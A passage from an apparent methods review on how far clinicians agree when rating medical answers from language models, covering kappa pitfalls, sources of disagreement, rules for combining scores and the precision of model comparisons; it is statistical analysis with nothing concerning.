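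A kappa also needs a closer look when the coefficient doesn't match the number of raters. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. The eight surgeons form 28 pairs, but the paper reports only one Cohen's kappa for each judgement. Kabak and colleagues likewise report one Cohen's kappa, 0.79, for three physicians who used a five-point scale. This value might be the average of the three pairs, the value for one pair, or a mislabelled Fleiss kappa. Their paper doesn't specify which, and it gives no confidence interval or weights. An average of 0.79 could come from three pairs with similar agreement, or from two pairs that agreed closely and one that didn't.

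The physicians' mean scores in that study also need checking. For three of the four medical topics, their means (4.38, 4.45 and 4.36) match those from a language model that graded the same system to two decimal places, which would be a remarkable coincidence. The team published the physicians' responses as a supplement, so other researchers can investigate both the means and the kappa.

Sometimes the calculation may be fine but the definition of "agreement" is unusual. *DIYHealth Suite* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gives health advice for use at home. Five raters ranked six models' answers to each question from best to worst. The researchers counted two raters as agreeing if their ranks for an answer were no more than one place apart. With this rule, Cohen's kappa for pairs of raters ranged from 0.645 to 0.808 over all the tasks, with a low of 0.585 in one group of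 tasks. The researchers described most of the values as "substantial", citing Landis and Koch.

Giving credit for near misses is reasonable with ranks, but the label no longer has its usual meaning. Suppose that, for every question, one rater ranks the six answers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and another ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5. They never give an answer the same rank, so they always disagree about which is best. Ordinary kappa would be −0.20. If ranks one place apart count as agreement, the raters agree on everything and kappa is 1.

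Counting ranks within one place of each other as agreement also raises the agreement expected by chance. Two random rankings of six answers give an answer the same rank 17% of the time, and ranks within one place of each other 44% of the time. Liu and colleagues don't specify which rate they used. If two raters were within one place on 80% of answers, kappa would be 0.64 with the correct rate of 44%, and 0.76 with the exact-match rate of 17%. The paper should also have reported exact agreement or a standard weighted kappa.

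### Questions to ask about a reported 0.60

Suppose an abstract states only that "agreement between clinicians was moderate (κ = 0.60)". A reader can learn much more by looking for the answers to these questions in the full paper:

- Which coefficient is it, and did the team weight the scores or merge any categories? An unweighted 0.60 on a five-point scale can hide many harmless one-point differences. A quadratic-weighted 0.60 usually means that some clinicians were several points apart.
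- What was the raw agreement? With Fleiss kappa, the reader can work out the expected agreement as (P − κ)/(1 − κ), where P is the raw agreement. If P is 0.93 and kappa is 0.60, the expected agreement is 0.825, so about nine ratings in ten must have been the same score. If the scale has five points and P is below 0.68, at least one of the published figures is wrong.
- How many answers did the raters share, and what is the confidence interval? A study may have graded 500 answers but calculated kappa on 20 of them.
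- Does the figure cover one dimension or several? The abstract may give the kappa for correctness when the main claim is about safety.
- Did the team calculate it before the raters discussed their scores, and did it include everyone who rated?
- Which answers did the clinicians disagree about? If the paper publishes every rater's scores, the reader can check whether the disagreements were between 4 and 5 on harmless wording, or between 1 and 5 on a drug dose.

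## Why clinicians disagree about the same answer

A team that wants to reduce disagreement among its clinicians needs to know the cause. A calibration session may help if one rater is stricter than the others, but it won't help much if the question leaves out the patient's age and each rater assumes a different one.

Each cause of disagreement tends to produce a different pattern in the ratings. A team can see most of these patterns only if several clinicians rate the same answers and each clinician rates some answers twice.

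| Cause | Pattern in the ratings | Can better instructions remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| One rater is strict throughout | Scores are lower than colleagues' by a similar amount on good and bad answers | Mostly, with clear anchors |
| One rater reacts differently to certain cases | The rater's average is normal, but they depart from colleagues on one kind of answer, and do so again on repeats | Only if the rater misread a rule |
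| Inconsistency from day to day | The rater's own scores change on repeats, in no steady direction | A little |
| Unclear criteria | Agreement is low on one dimension, and raters form groups whose members agree with each other | Yes |
| Missing patient details | Raters split mostly on questions that lack details, and agree more once the team supplies them | Partly |
| Limited expertise | Raters outside the field abstain, report low confidence or choose the midpoint, while specialists agree | No, the team needs different raters |
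| An open clinical question | Specialists with all the details disagree, and each gives the same score again later | No |

### Strictness, unusual reactions and inconsistency

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla rate the same four answers. Ana gives them 5, 4, 4 and 3. Ben gives them 4, 3, 3 and 2, ranking them as Ana does but scoring each a point lower. Carla gives them 5, 4, 2 and 5. Her average is the same as Ana's, but she disagrees about which answers are good, perhaps because she once treated a patient who was harmed after following similar advice.

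*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) expresses a rating as a sum:

score = overall average + answer effect + rater effect + interaction + error

Ben's strictness is a rater effect. Carla's reaction is an interaction, because it depends on both the rater and the answer. To distinguish it from error, the team has to ask Carla to rate the answers again. If she gives 5, 4, 2 and 5 a month later, she has a stable view. If she gives 4, 5, 4 and 3, her earlier scores were partly random error.

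The book *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, calls these three problems level noise, stable pattern noise and occasion noise. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025) apply the terms to doctors in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that when language models are the raters, strictness moves all the scores up or down, while interactions change their order. Many reactions like Carla's could therefore put the wrong model first.

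Differences in how strictly clinicians grade are the easiest cause of disagreement to spot. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), one of four raters averaged 2.47 on the main scale, while the others averaged between 2.09 and 2.21. That rater's weighted kappa with each colleague was about 0.69, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 among the other three.

A rater who looks strict may be applying a different rule. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers from language models to invented mental health messages. One thing they scored was whether each answer made the limits of an AI clear. Rater A averaged 3.8 out of 5, while Rater C averaged 2.1 and gave 332 answers a 2. In an interview afterwards, Rater C said that an answer earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded users that they were talking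 to an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

Krippendorff's alpha for this dimension was −0.203. The gap between the psychiatrists' average scores explains this better than Jafari and colleagues' interpretation that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low, because the single-rater ICC was slightly positive, at 0.087.

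Clinicians can be quite inconsistent when they judge the same case on different days. Dlugos and colleagues describe a survey in which surgeons judged the same 19 test cases twice, and on 12 of the cases at least 20% of the responses changed. Consistency also depends on the case. According to *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, pathologists who re-read breast biopsies after six months repeated their own diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer, but only 53% of the time for benign tissue with atypia (abnormal-looking cells). If clinicians can't reproduce their own judgments on borderline cases, they are unlikely to match each other's.

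### The HealthBench decomposition

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) is the largest attempt to measure these sources of disagreement in ratings of medical answers. HealthBench is OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians, and the paper analyses the part that tests how well physicians agree. Each physician read a conversation, a model's answer and one criterion, then marked whether the answer met the criterion. The 34 criteria included whether the answer referred an emergency and whether it asked for missing information.

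186 physicians made 60,896 judgments about 29,511 cases, where a case is one combination of conversation, answer and criterion. They marked the criterion as met 77.0% of the time. In 22.5% of cases, the physicians did not all agree.

Borgohain and Mariathas coded each judgment as 1 or 0 and fitted a linear mixed model to estimate how much of the variation in judgments is associated with differences between physicians and how much with differences between criteria. The residual is the variation that neither explains.

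| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Physicians account for only a small share of the variance. A variance of 0.0043 between physicians means that a typical physician's rate of "met" verdicts differed from the average by about seven percentage points. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual rates, the overall disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points, so replacing strict or lenient physicians would have done very little to improve agreement. The psychiatrists differed much more in how high they scored, probably because a five-point scale for a broad quality leaves more room for personal standards than a narrow yes-or-no criterion.

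The criterion's 15.8% share mostly reflects that models meet some criteria more often than others, not that some criteria caused far more disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed disagreement itself, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of it. When they also allowed each physician a personal standard for each criterion, those standards absorbed about half of the criterion's share. This suggests that physicians' individual readings of the criteria mattered more than their general strictness.

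Borgohain and Mariathas describe the residual as pattern noise plus occasion noise, which overstates the disagreement. Their model has no term for the case, so the residual also includes real differences between answers that the physicians judged alike. Two physicians who judged the same case disagreed about 22% of the time. For yes-or-no judgments, the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. By this rough calculation, disagreement makes up about 61% of the variation, including the 2.4% from strictness. At least a fifth of all the variation is in the residual but is not disagreement.

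Most of the disagreement was specific to individual cases, and Borgohain and Mariathas could predict very little of it. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed significantly in how often physicians disagreed. Criteria that called for value judgments produced slightly more disagreement, but wording and length together explained only about 1% of the disagreement. A model that used simple text features, such as word counts, was only slightly better than chance at predicting which cases physicians would disagree on.

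Borgohain and Mariathas also found no benefit when physicians judged cases in their own specialty. This is weak evidence, because they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had received.

### The role of missing context

The most useful finding concerns conversations with missing information. In a separate process, physicians had labelled some conversations by type of uncertainty. They used "reducible" for uncertainty from missing context or ambiguous phrasing, which another question to the patient might have resolved, and "irreducible" for cases where the medicine itself was unclear. The table covers the 8,526 cases with these labels.

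| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Reducible uncertainty multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55 (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06), while irreducible uncertainty made no detectable difference. A second set of labels gave a similar result, with physicians disagreeing on 35.3% of cases that lacked enough context and 25.8% of cases that had enough.

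Physicians may have filled the gaps differently, for example by picturing patients of different ages. The criteria could also explain the disagreement. Physicians disagreed most, at 30.0%, on the group of criteria about seeking context, which apply when a conversation is vague. They may have been disagreeing about how many questions a model should ask, rather than about the patient. To find out, a team could add the missing details to a random half of the conversations and compare the disagreement rates.

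Physicians can agree that nobody knows the best treatment, and therefore that an answer was right to say so, even if they would disagree about which treatment to recommend. This may explain the result for irreducible uncertainty.

Missing context also explains little of the disagreement. The uncertainty labels accounted for about 3.4% of the variation. This figure is low partly because the labels describe whole conversations, not whether a gap mattered for a particular answer and criterion. Supplying more patient details is worthwhile, but these data don't suggest that it would remove most disagreement.

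The data have three other limits. In 94.1% of cases there were only two graders, so when they disagreed, nobody can tell which physician had the unusual view. The judgments were yes or no, so a split could come from a slight difference of opinion or a complete one. No physician judged the same case twice, so stable reactions to particular cases can't be separated from inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that inconsistency could account for 20% to 40% of the residual, but they base this on the study of pathologists re-reading biopsies, which is a very different task.

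### Why 2.4% and 0.43 are not comparable

The 2.4% that Borgohain and Mariathas report is the share of variation that comes from who did the rating, so a low value is good. They contrast it with a much higher clinician ICC of 0.43 on five-point scales, and suggest that yes-or-no judgments may have limited the variation they could observe. But the 0.43 is the share of variation that comes from real differences between answers, where a high value is good, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If every HealthBench physician had been equally strict, the 2.4% would have fallen to zero, but they could still have disagreed about a fifth of the cases.

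The 0.43 comes from *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for medical language models. Twenty clinicians scored subsets of 56 model outputs for accuracy, completeness and clarity. Before calculating the ICC, Bedi and colleagues rescaled each clinician's scores to have the same mean and spread. This removes differences in strictness, so MedHELM's equivalent of the 2.4% is zero by design.

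The 0.43 is also for the average of two clinicians' scores. The standard conversion gives about 0.27 for one clinician. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) found a similar gap, with an ICC for overall quality of 0.272 for one clinician and 0.529 for the average of three.

The agreement rate gives a fairer estimate of kappa for HealthBench. Physicians agreed on about 78% of judgments, and with 77% of verdicts "met", they would agree on about 65% by chance. Kappa is therefore about 0.38, higher than 0.27. The comparison is loose, because HealthBench's easy and hard criteria add variation that physicians readily agree on, and some pairs of MedHELM clinicians may have rated as few as two of the same outputs. But it doesn't support the idea that the yes-or-no format made HealthBench physicians less reliable.

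### One criterion with two meanings

*Comparing Two Model Designs for Clinical Note Generation* (Brake and Schaaf, 2024) shows how an unclear criterion can divide a panel. Five reviewers, three of them medical experts, checked 80 computer-written notes of doctors' appointments. One design wrote the whole note at once, while the other used a separate model for each section. Newer models have long overtaken both, but the same disagreement could easily occur today.

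| Criterion | Fleiss kappa, all five reviewers |
|---|---|
| The patient's age stays the same throughout | 0.72 |
| The patient's gender stays the same throughout | 0.72 |
| The injured body part stays the same throughout | 0.41 |
| The sections are coherent with each other | 0.18 |

Brake and Schaaf learned from talking to the reviewers afterwards that two of the medical experts had marked a note as incoherent if the treatment plan left out a problem from the patient's history. The other three reviewers had looked only for contradictions. The instructions supported both readings. A plan was acceptable if it looked reasonable and didn't contradict the history, but if the history discussed depression, the plan was supposed to discuss it too.

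Reviewers' interpretations also affected which design they preferred. The two who looked for omissions preferred the separate models, and the three who looked for contradictions preferred the single model. Averaging over all five would have hidden this difference.

Cohen's kappa was 0.45 between the two experts who shared an interpretation, while Fleiss kappa was 0.11 across all three medical experts. The shared interpretation probably explains much of the difference, although one pair of experts and 80 notes are too few to confirm this. The two experts were still far from perfect agreement.

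The other criteria had smaller problems. Some reviewers accepted "left foot pain" in one section and "left big toe pain" in another as the same body part, while others didn't. One example in the codebook could have settled this. On age and gender, all five reviewers understood the task and the correct answer was in the note. Brake and Schaaf checked the disputed notes and found that the disagreements came from reviewers' mistakes and that the majority was always right.

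### What raters' confidence can show

Asking clinicians how sure they are helps to separate hard cases from careless ratings. Holley, Daly and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*, had five clinicians read 125 journal entries that a language model had written to resemble patients' own words. The entries were not answers to medical questions. The clinicians rated each entry as showing no, low, moderate or high risk of suicidal thoughts, and gave their confidence from 1 to 10. Holley and colleagues gave them almost no instructions because they wanted the clinicians to work as they normally would.

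Fleiss kappa was 0.54 overall, but it rose steeply with the clinicians' average confidence.

| Average confidence | Entries | Fleiss kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Below 7.5 | 42 | 0.12 |
| 7.5 to below 8.5 | 62 | 0.63 |
| 8.5 or above | 21 | 1.00 |

The clinicians evidently knew which entries were difficult. They agreed completely on 21 entries and little more than chance would predict on 42, so a single kappa of 0.54 describes neither group. Part of the difference in agreement may come from a different mix of ratings in each group, which also affects kappa.

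The paper also gives "exact agreement" as 56%, which can't be the share of matching pairs. With a kappa of 0.54, a 56% share would imply only about 4% agreement by chance, but chance agreement with four categories is at least 25%. Either the 56% is the share of something else, such as unanimous entries, or one of the figures is wrong.

Each clinician's confidence might show why an entry was difficult, which the panel's average can't. If one clinician is unsure while four colleagues are confident and agree, that clinician probably lacks the relevant expertise. The digestive specialist who called most dialogues outside that specialty a tie would fit this pattern. If all five are unsure, the entry is probably ambiguous or leaves out information they need. Philipp and colleagues saw signs of both, since physicians abstained more on hard questions but differed greatly in how often they abstained.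 If all five are confident but disagree, the likely causes are an unclear criterion or a real difference of medical opinion.

### Which disagreements instructions can remove

Having experts discuss a disagreement is one way to test whether it can be removed. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 breast pathologists judged whether ten difficult biopsies showed atypia, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.22. The group then met twice to discuss the same cases, with 11 pathologists at one meeting and nine at the other.

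After the meetings, the number of unanimous cases rose from two to four. In one of them, a vote of 9 to 4 became 11 to 0, so discussion apparently resolved the pathologists' disagreement. Another case was split 7 to 6 before the meetings and 5 to 4 afterwards. If experts remain evenly split after comparing their reasons, the sample probably has no clear answer under current definitions.

In a third case, the vote was 10 to 3 in favour of atypia at first and 6 to 3 against after discussion. Fewer people voted the second time, but at least three must have changed their minds. They may have noticed something they had missed, or followed a persuasive colleague. The votes look the same either way, so agreement after a discussion doesn't prove that the disagreement was a misunderstanding.

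Clinicians can disagree about an answer because the question leaves out details about the patient. Raters will agree more if a codebook tells them to assume that the patient has no other illnesses, but their ratings can then miss real faults. For example, two of five clinicians might reject an answer because it would be dangerous for someone with kidney disease. The model should have asked about this, but under the codebook's instruction the ratings would not show that fault.

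Differences in values cause the same difficulty. A rule requiring every answer to state that it comes from an AI would have brought Raters A and C much closer together. It would also have settled, in Rater C's favour, a question on which psychiatrists reasonably disagree. The team may need to settle that question, but it should report the rule as a choice about what a good answer is, and not present the higher kappa as evidence that the experts agreed.

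Some tasks leave less room for disagreement than others. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians' agreement with each other ranged from 67% on one set of diagnostic cases to 92% on another. Differences in scoring may explain part of that range, but a panel with lower agreement isn't necessarily less careful.

### Training raters or reporting the spread

The argument for training raters is that their scores are hard to interpret when they are answering different questions. Some raters judged "coherence" by omissions and others by contradictions, so the average score measured neither. Training also makes a model's score depend less on which clinicians were available. Dlugos and colleagues similarly think that a patient's care should not depend on which doctor they see.

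Jafari and colleagues argue for reporting the spread of ratings. Their psychiatrists had a 90-minute calibration session with practice ratings, but the single-rater ICC was still between 0.087 and 0.295 on all eight dimensions. They doubt that more training would help, because longer discussion might teach the raters to conform. They also object to averaging the scores. Rater A gave one answer a 4 for making its limits clear, Rater C gave it a 2, and the average of 3 matched neither rater's standard. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start rating, then reporting the scores by approach.

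This is a good objection to averaging, but weaker evidence that training can't work. The study had only one psychiatrist for each approach, so their differences could reflect personal habits rather than schools of thought. The interviews took place after the ratings, so the psychiatrists may have been explaining their scores in hindsight. The largest disagreement was over whether an answer had to contain a particular reminder, which a codebook could have specified.

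A team can get most of the benefit of both approaches by fixing unclear wording in a practice round, then asking clinicians to briefly explain each low score in the main round. Where they still disagree for medical reasons, the paper should report the split and the reasons. "Three of five clinicians accepted this advice, and two rejected it because it didn't mention the kidneys" is more useful to a hospital than a mean of 3.8.

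## Turning the ratings into a result

A team usually needs one result for each answer and one for each model, even if it publishes every disagreement between its clinicians. The rule for combining the scores can determine whether readers see a warning raised by only one clinician.

### Combining the scores for one answer

Suppose five clinicians rate an answer about a heart drug on a scale where a dangerous error earns a 1. They give it 5, 5, 4, 4 and 1. The clinician who gave the 1 noticed that the dose is ten times too high, and the other four missed it.

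| Rule | Result | What happens to the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.8 | It lowers the score a little |
| Median | 4 | It disappears |
| Majority vote on the exact score | None, because 4 and 5 have two votes each | It disappears |
| Majority vote on "at least 4" | Acceptable, by four votes to one | It loses the vote |
| Worst score | 1 | It decides the result |
| Further rater | 1 if that rater spots the dose, otherwise probably 4 or 5 | It prompts a second look |
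| Discussion to consensus | 1 if the clinician persuades the others, otherwise probably 4 | It depends on the discussion |

The mean uses every score, so it can pick up small differences between models. But a mean of 3.8 looks like a decent answer with minor faults, even though the fifth clinician gave it a 1 for an error the other four missed. If the fifth had also missed the error and given a 4, the mean would have been 4.4.

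The median would have been 4 either way. That is useful when a rater clicks the wrong box, but it also means a rater's correct warning doesn't change the result.

Majority voting works badly for faults that are easy to miss. If each clinician on a panel of five has an independent 30% chance of noticing a dangerous error, at least three will notice it only 16% of the time, while at least one will notice it 83% of the time.

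Using the panel's worst score for each answer catches the largest number of dangerous answers, but it lets one mistaken clinician flag a safe one. If each clinician wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, a panel of five will flag nearly 10% of them. Among 300 answers, 30 of them dangerous, the panel would flag about 25 dangerous answers and 26 safe ones. Another expert could then check those 51 answers instead of all 300, which is probably the best use of scarce expert time.

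The sixth rater should look up the dose rather than give another general impression. Just adding a sixth score of 1 to the average would still give 3.3. The check also depends on at least one of the five clinicians noticing the error.

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, combined ratings differently for accuracy and safety. Five clinicians with expertise in kidney disease or diabetes rated 252 chatbot answers to questions about diabetic kidney disease. The team averaged the five accuracy scores but counted an answer as unsafe only if at least three clinicians flagged it. By that rule, 30 answers (11.9%) were unsafe.

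Fleiss kappa for safety was 0.854, which implies that the clinicians disagreed on roughly 11 to 22 answers. If only one clinician flagged each of those answers as unsafe, counting any answer with at least one flag would have raised the unsafe total from 30 to about 52. A team that uses majority voting for safety should therefore also publish how many answers had one or two flags.

Two kidney specialists then described what was wrong with each of the 30 unsafe answers. One answer gave fixed daily fluid limits, some as low as 600 to 800 ml, without accounting for how much urine the patient passed or whether they had heart failure.

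### Agreement after discussion

A clinician who explains a dosing error to four colleagues will probably persuade them, so discussion can preserve a warning that a majority vote would discard. But agreement after discussion doesn't measure reliability, because the clinicians have influenced each other's ratings.

In *Assessing Readability and DISCERN Quality of Osteoporosis Education Materials* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), three specialists scored 12 texts written by language models for patients. They used DISCERN, a 16-item questionnaire on the quality of health information, which gave 192 item scores. Fleiss kappa for the items ranged from 0.68 to 0.82. The specialists then discussed their differences and reached 100% agreement.

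The procedure guaranteed the 100% agreement because the three raters had to settle on one score, whether evidence or fatigue led them to it. If discussion failed, they adopted the majority view. Under that rule, the clinician who spotted the wrong dose would have had to persuade at least two of the other four.

Miao and colleagues rightly report the earlier kappas too, but these don't quite match their count of 14 disputed item scores. All 16 items had a kappa below 1, which requires at least one dispute per item, so there should be at least 16 disputes. The researchers may have counted only larger differences.

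To measure the reliability of consensus scores, a team would have to compare the conclusions of two panels that discussed the same answers separately. Few teams can do that, so they should calculate agreement from the scores that raters gave before they talked. Yu and colleagues' panel discussed only practice answers, and the researchers locked the formal scores before combining them.

### Why a panel average is steadier than one rater

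Combining independent scores from several clinicians partly cancels their individual errors, since one may be too harsh on an answer that another treats too generously. The quality of the answer affects all their scores, so it doesn't cancel.

In the kidney study, the ICC for accuracy was 0.647 for one rater. About 65% of the variation in single scores came from differences between answers, and about 35% from the raters. Averaging five raters' scores leaves the 0.647 unchanged but divides the other 0.353 by five, which gives 0.071. Differences between answers then account for 0.647 / (0.647 + 0.071), or 0.90, of the variation in the averaged scores, close to the 0.902 reported in the paper.

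The Spearman-Brown formula does the same calculation in one step. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of k raters is:

Rₖ = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) tested the formula on people's ratings of how similar two words were. They collected two new sets of ratings for 353 word pairs, with 13 ratings per pair in each set. Single ratings from the two sets had a reliability of 0.574. The averages of 13 ratings had a reliability of 0.940, close to the 0.946 that the formula predicts.

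The formula assumes that added raters are interchangeable with the existing ones (*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, 2026). If a team adds five medical students to a panel of five kidney specialists, the gain could be smaller than the formula predicts.

Averaging also helps little when individual scores are very unreliable. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians scored 90 answers from three language models to questions posted on a medical forum. The average of their scores had an ICC of only 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.59). Applied in reverse, the formula gives an ICC of about 0.16 for one physician.

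| Raters averaged | Kidney study, accuracy | Medical forum study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

The forum study would have needed about 47 physicians to reach 0.90. Afolabi and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the subjectivity of what they measured, which is plausible, but the design probably contributed too. Their physicians included a radiologist and an anaesthetist, whereas the kidney panel rated answers in its own field, against a written reference for each question and after a calibration session. The forum study also gives one coefficient for all five dimensions, so readers can't tell which of them lowered the agreement.

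Ten members of the public scored the same 90 answers, and the ICC for their average was 0.50. Afolabi and colleagues call the two groups similar, but there were twice as many laypeople as physicians. The formula gives an ICC of about 0.09 for one layperson, compared with 0.16 for one physician.

Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both coefficients. The coefficient for the average measures the reliability of the published scores, and the coefficient for a single rater indicates the reliability to expect if a hospital has one doctor check each answer. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent formula for majority votes, so the 0.854 in the kidney study describes individual safety verdicts. The majority verdicts are probably more reliable, by an unknown amount.

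### Errors that all the raters share

If every clinician on a panel scores an answer one point too high, the average is also one point too high. Adding more clinicians with the same bias makes the average more precise but doesn't correct the error. High agreement between clinicians doesn't reveal the bias either, as the flecainide example showed.

*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) found clear signs of this problem. Three oral surgery experts scored answers to 50 questions about a German guideline on oral cancer. Only some of the systems could look up the guideline. Before a second round of scoring, the researchers removed all citations to hide which systems these were, then asked the experts to guess. The experts were right 98.5% of the time, so any preference for systems with the guideline could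 have affected their scores. The ICC was 0.965.

Scores had also drifted upward between the rounds. One system with access to the guideline went from an average of 3.80 to 4.78. Vollmer and colleagues regard this as consistent with the experts expecting more of such systems, but the experts probably also became more lenient in general. The 650 answers in the second round averaged 4.41, so even if every other answer had scored 5, the four original models without access would have averaged about 3.1, up from 2.7. Agreement among the three experts stayed excellent because their scores rose together.

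Two reliable panels can even measure unrelated things. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalysed ratings of 1,600 news summaries by three experts and five crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Both panels had the same instructions. For coherence, the reliability of the average was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, yet the two panels' averages had a correlation of only 0.04. The experts' scores depended partly on which system had written the summary, while the crowdworkers' scores depended more on which article it summarised. Two panels of clinicians would probably agree more than these did, but high reliability within each panel wouldn't prove it.

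### How precise a model's mean score is

A model's mean score would change if the team had picked other questions or other clinicians. In a crossed design, with N answers and n raters, the variance of the mean is:

variance = answers / N + raters / n + residual / (N × n)

"Answers" is the variance in underlying scores between answers, "raters" is the variance in strictness between clinicians, and "residual" is the remaining variance, including clinicians' unusual reactions to particular answers. The standard error is the square root of the total.

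Suppose the variance components are 0.60 for answers, 0.05 for raters and 0.35 for the residual, which gives an ICC of 0.60 for one rater. If five raters each grade the same 50 answers, the variance of the mean rating is 0.60/50 + 0.05/5 + 0.35/250 = 0.0234, and the standard error is 0.153. A mean of 3.8 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.5 to 4.1.

| Answers | Raters | Ratings | Standard error |
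|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 0.153 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 0.133 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 0.129 |
| 125 | 2 | 250 | 0.177 |
| 25 | 10 | 250 | 0.174 |

Doubling the number of answers reduces the standard error slightly more than doubling the number of raters does, but neither comes close to halving it. The standard error can't fall below 0.10 with five raters, however many answers they score, or below 0.11 with 50 answers, however many clinicians rate them.

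For a fixed number of ratings, the error is smallest when the first two terms are equal. Here that happens when there are 12 times as many answers as raters, so having five raters grade the same 50 answers is close to the best use of 250 ratings. If the raters varied more in strictness, the best design would have more raters and fewer answers.

Research outside medicine is divided on whether to rate more answers or collect more ratings of each one. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of systems were more stable when raters scored many documents once than when they scored half as many twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could make a comparison more reproducible than fewer ratings on more items. The best split seems to depend on the task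 and the statistic. For a simple mean, it is usually better to rate more answers, provided that the team doesn't reduce the number of different clinicians to do so.

Many papers leave out the rater term, which is acceptable if the result is only meant to describe the clinicians who took part. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* makes the same point about language models used as raters, which researchers can treat as fixed if they are interested in those specific models. In the example, leaving out the rater term would reduce the standard error from 0.153 to 0.116, but the result would no longer apply to clinicians in general. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for differences between raters raised p-values, so studies needed more ratings to reach significance.

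### Why ratings of one answer are not independent

Five ratings of the same answer are correlated. If the team happened to choose an unusually easy question, all five will be high. Treating the 250 ratings in the example as independent would give a standard error of 0.063, less than half the correct figure.

The same applies to several answers to one question. Vollmer and colleagues put each of their 50 questions to each system three times, for 150 answers per system. Their sample size calculation assumed that these answers were independent, but differences between questions accounted for 70.9% of the variance in accuracy. With a correlation that high, 150 answers carry about as much information as 62 independent ones.

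*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which adjust for this. If the scores within a group are identical, the group counts as one observation, and if they are unrelated, each score counts separately. Vollmer and colleagues checked their results with a mixed-effects model, which estimates the variation between questions separately. The system with the guideline still scored 0.97 points above the average of the others (confidence interval 0.80 to 1.14). When each model answers each question once, a simpler remedy is to average the raters' scores for each answer and treat the question as the unit of analysis, as Yu and colleagues did.

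### Comparing models on the same questions

Models should answer the same questions, because questions differ so much in difficulty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons like this in general, because they make a test more sensitive without needing more questions. A hard question lowers both models' scores, so its difficulty cancels out of the difference between them, as a shared rater's strictness does.

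Suppose 0.45 of the 0.60 in the example comes from the difficulty of the question and only 0.15 from how well a model handles it. If two models answer different questions for different panels, the standard error of the difference between their means is √(2 × 0.0234) = 0.216. If they share the questions and the raters, it falls to √[2 × (0.15/50 + 0.35/250)] = 0.094. A lead of 0.3 points would be 1.4 standard errors with separate questions and panels, which could easily be chance, and 3.2 with shared ones, which is strong evidence of a real difference.

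A clinician's preference for one model's style doesn't cancel out in a paired comparison, because it affects only that model's scores. If the whole panel shares that preference, pairing removes none of the resulting bias.

Pairing also can't make up for having very few questions. In the kidney study, all six chatbots answered the same 42 questions. The safest gave 39 safe answers and the least safe gave 35, a gap of nearly ten percentage points, but the differences among the six were not statistically significant (p = 0.726). Yu and colleagues rightly warn that the lack of a significant difference doesn't show the chatbots are equally safe.

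### Clinicians as the yardstick for automated graders

A team may have a language model grade most of the answers and check its grades against clinicians' grades on a sample. The model can't be expected to match every clinician, because the clinicians disagree with each other. The natural benchmark for how well the model agrees with clinicians is therefore how well they agree with each other.

In *ClinConsensus*, for example, two groups of physicians each made 82,500 yes-or-no decisions on the same answers, which came from 11 models and covered 250 cases. The researchers measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well two sets of verdicts match on "met" and on "not met". A perfect match scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.5 here. The physicians' figure is the average of the scores for the 11 models, which ranged from 0.706 to 0.837.

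| Verdicts compared | With group 1 | With group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other group of physicians | – | – | 0.772 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 0.782 | 0.771 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-8B after training on physicians' verdicts | 0.844 | 0.808 | 0.826 |

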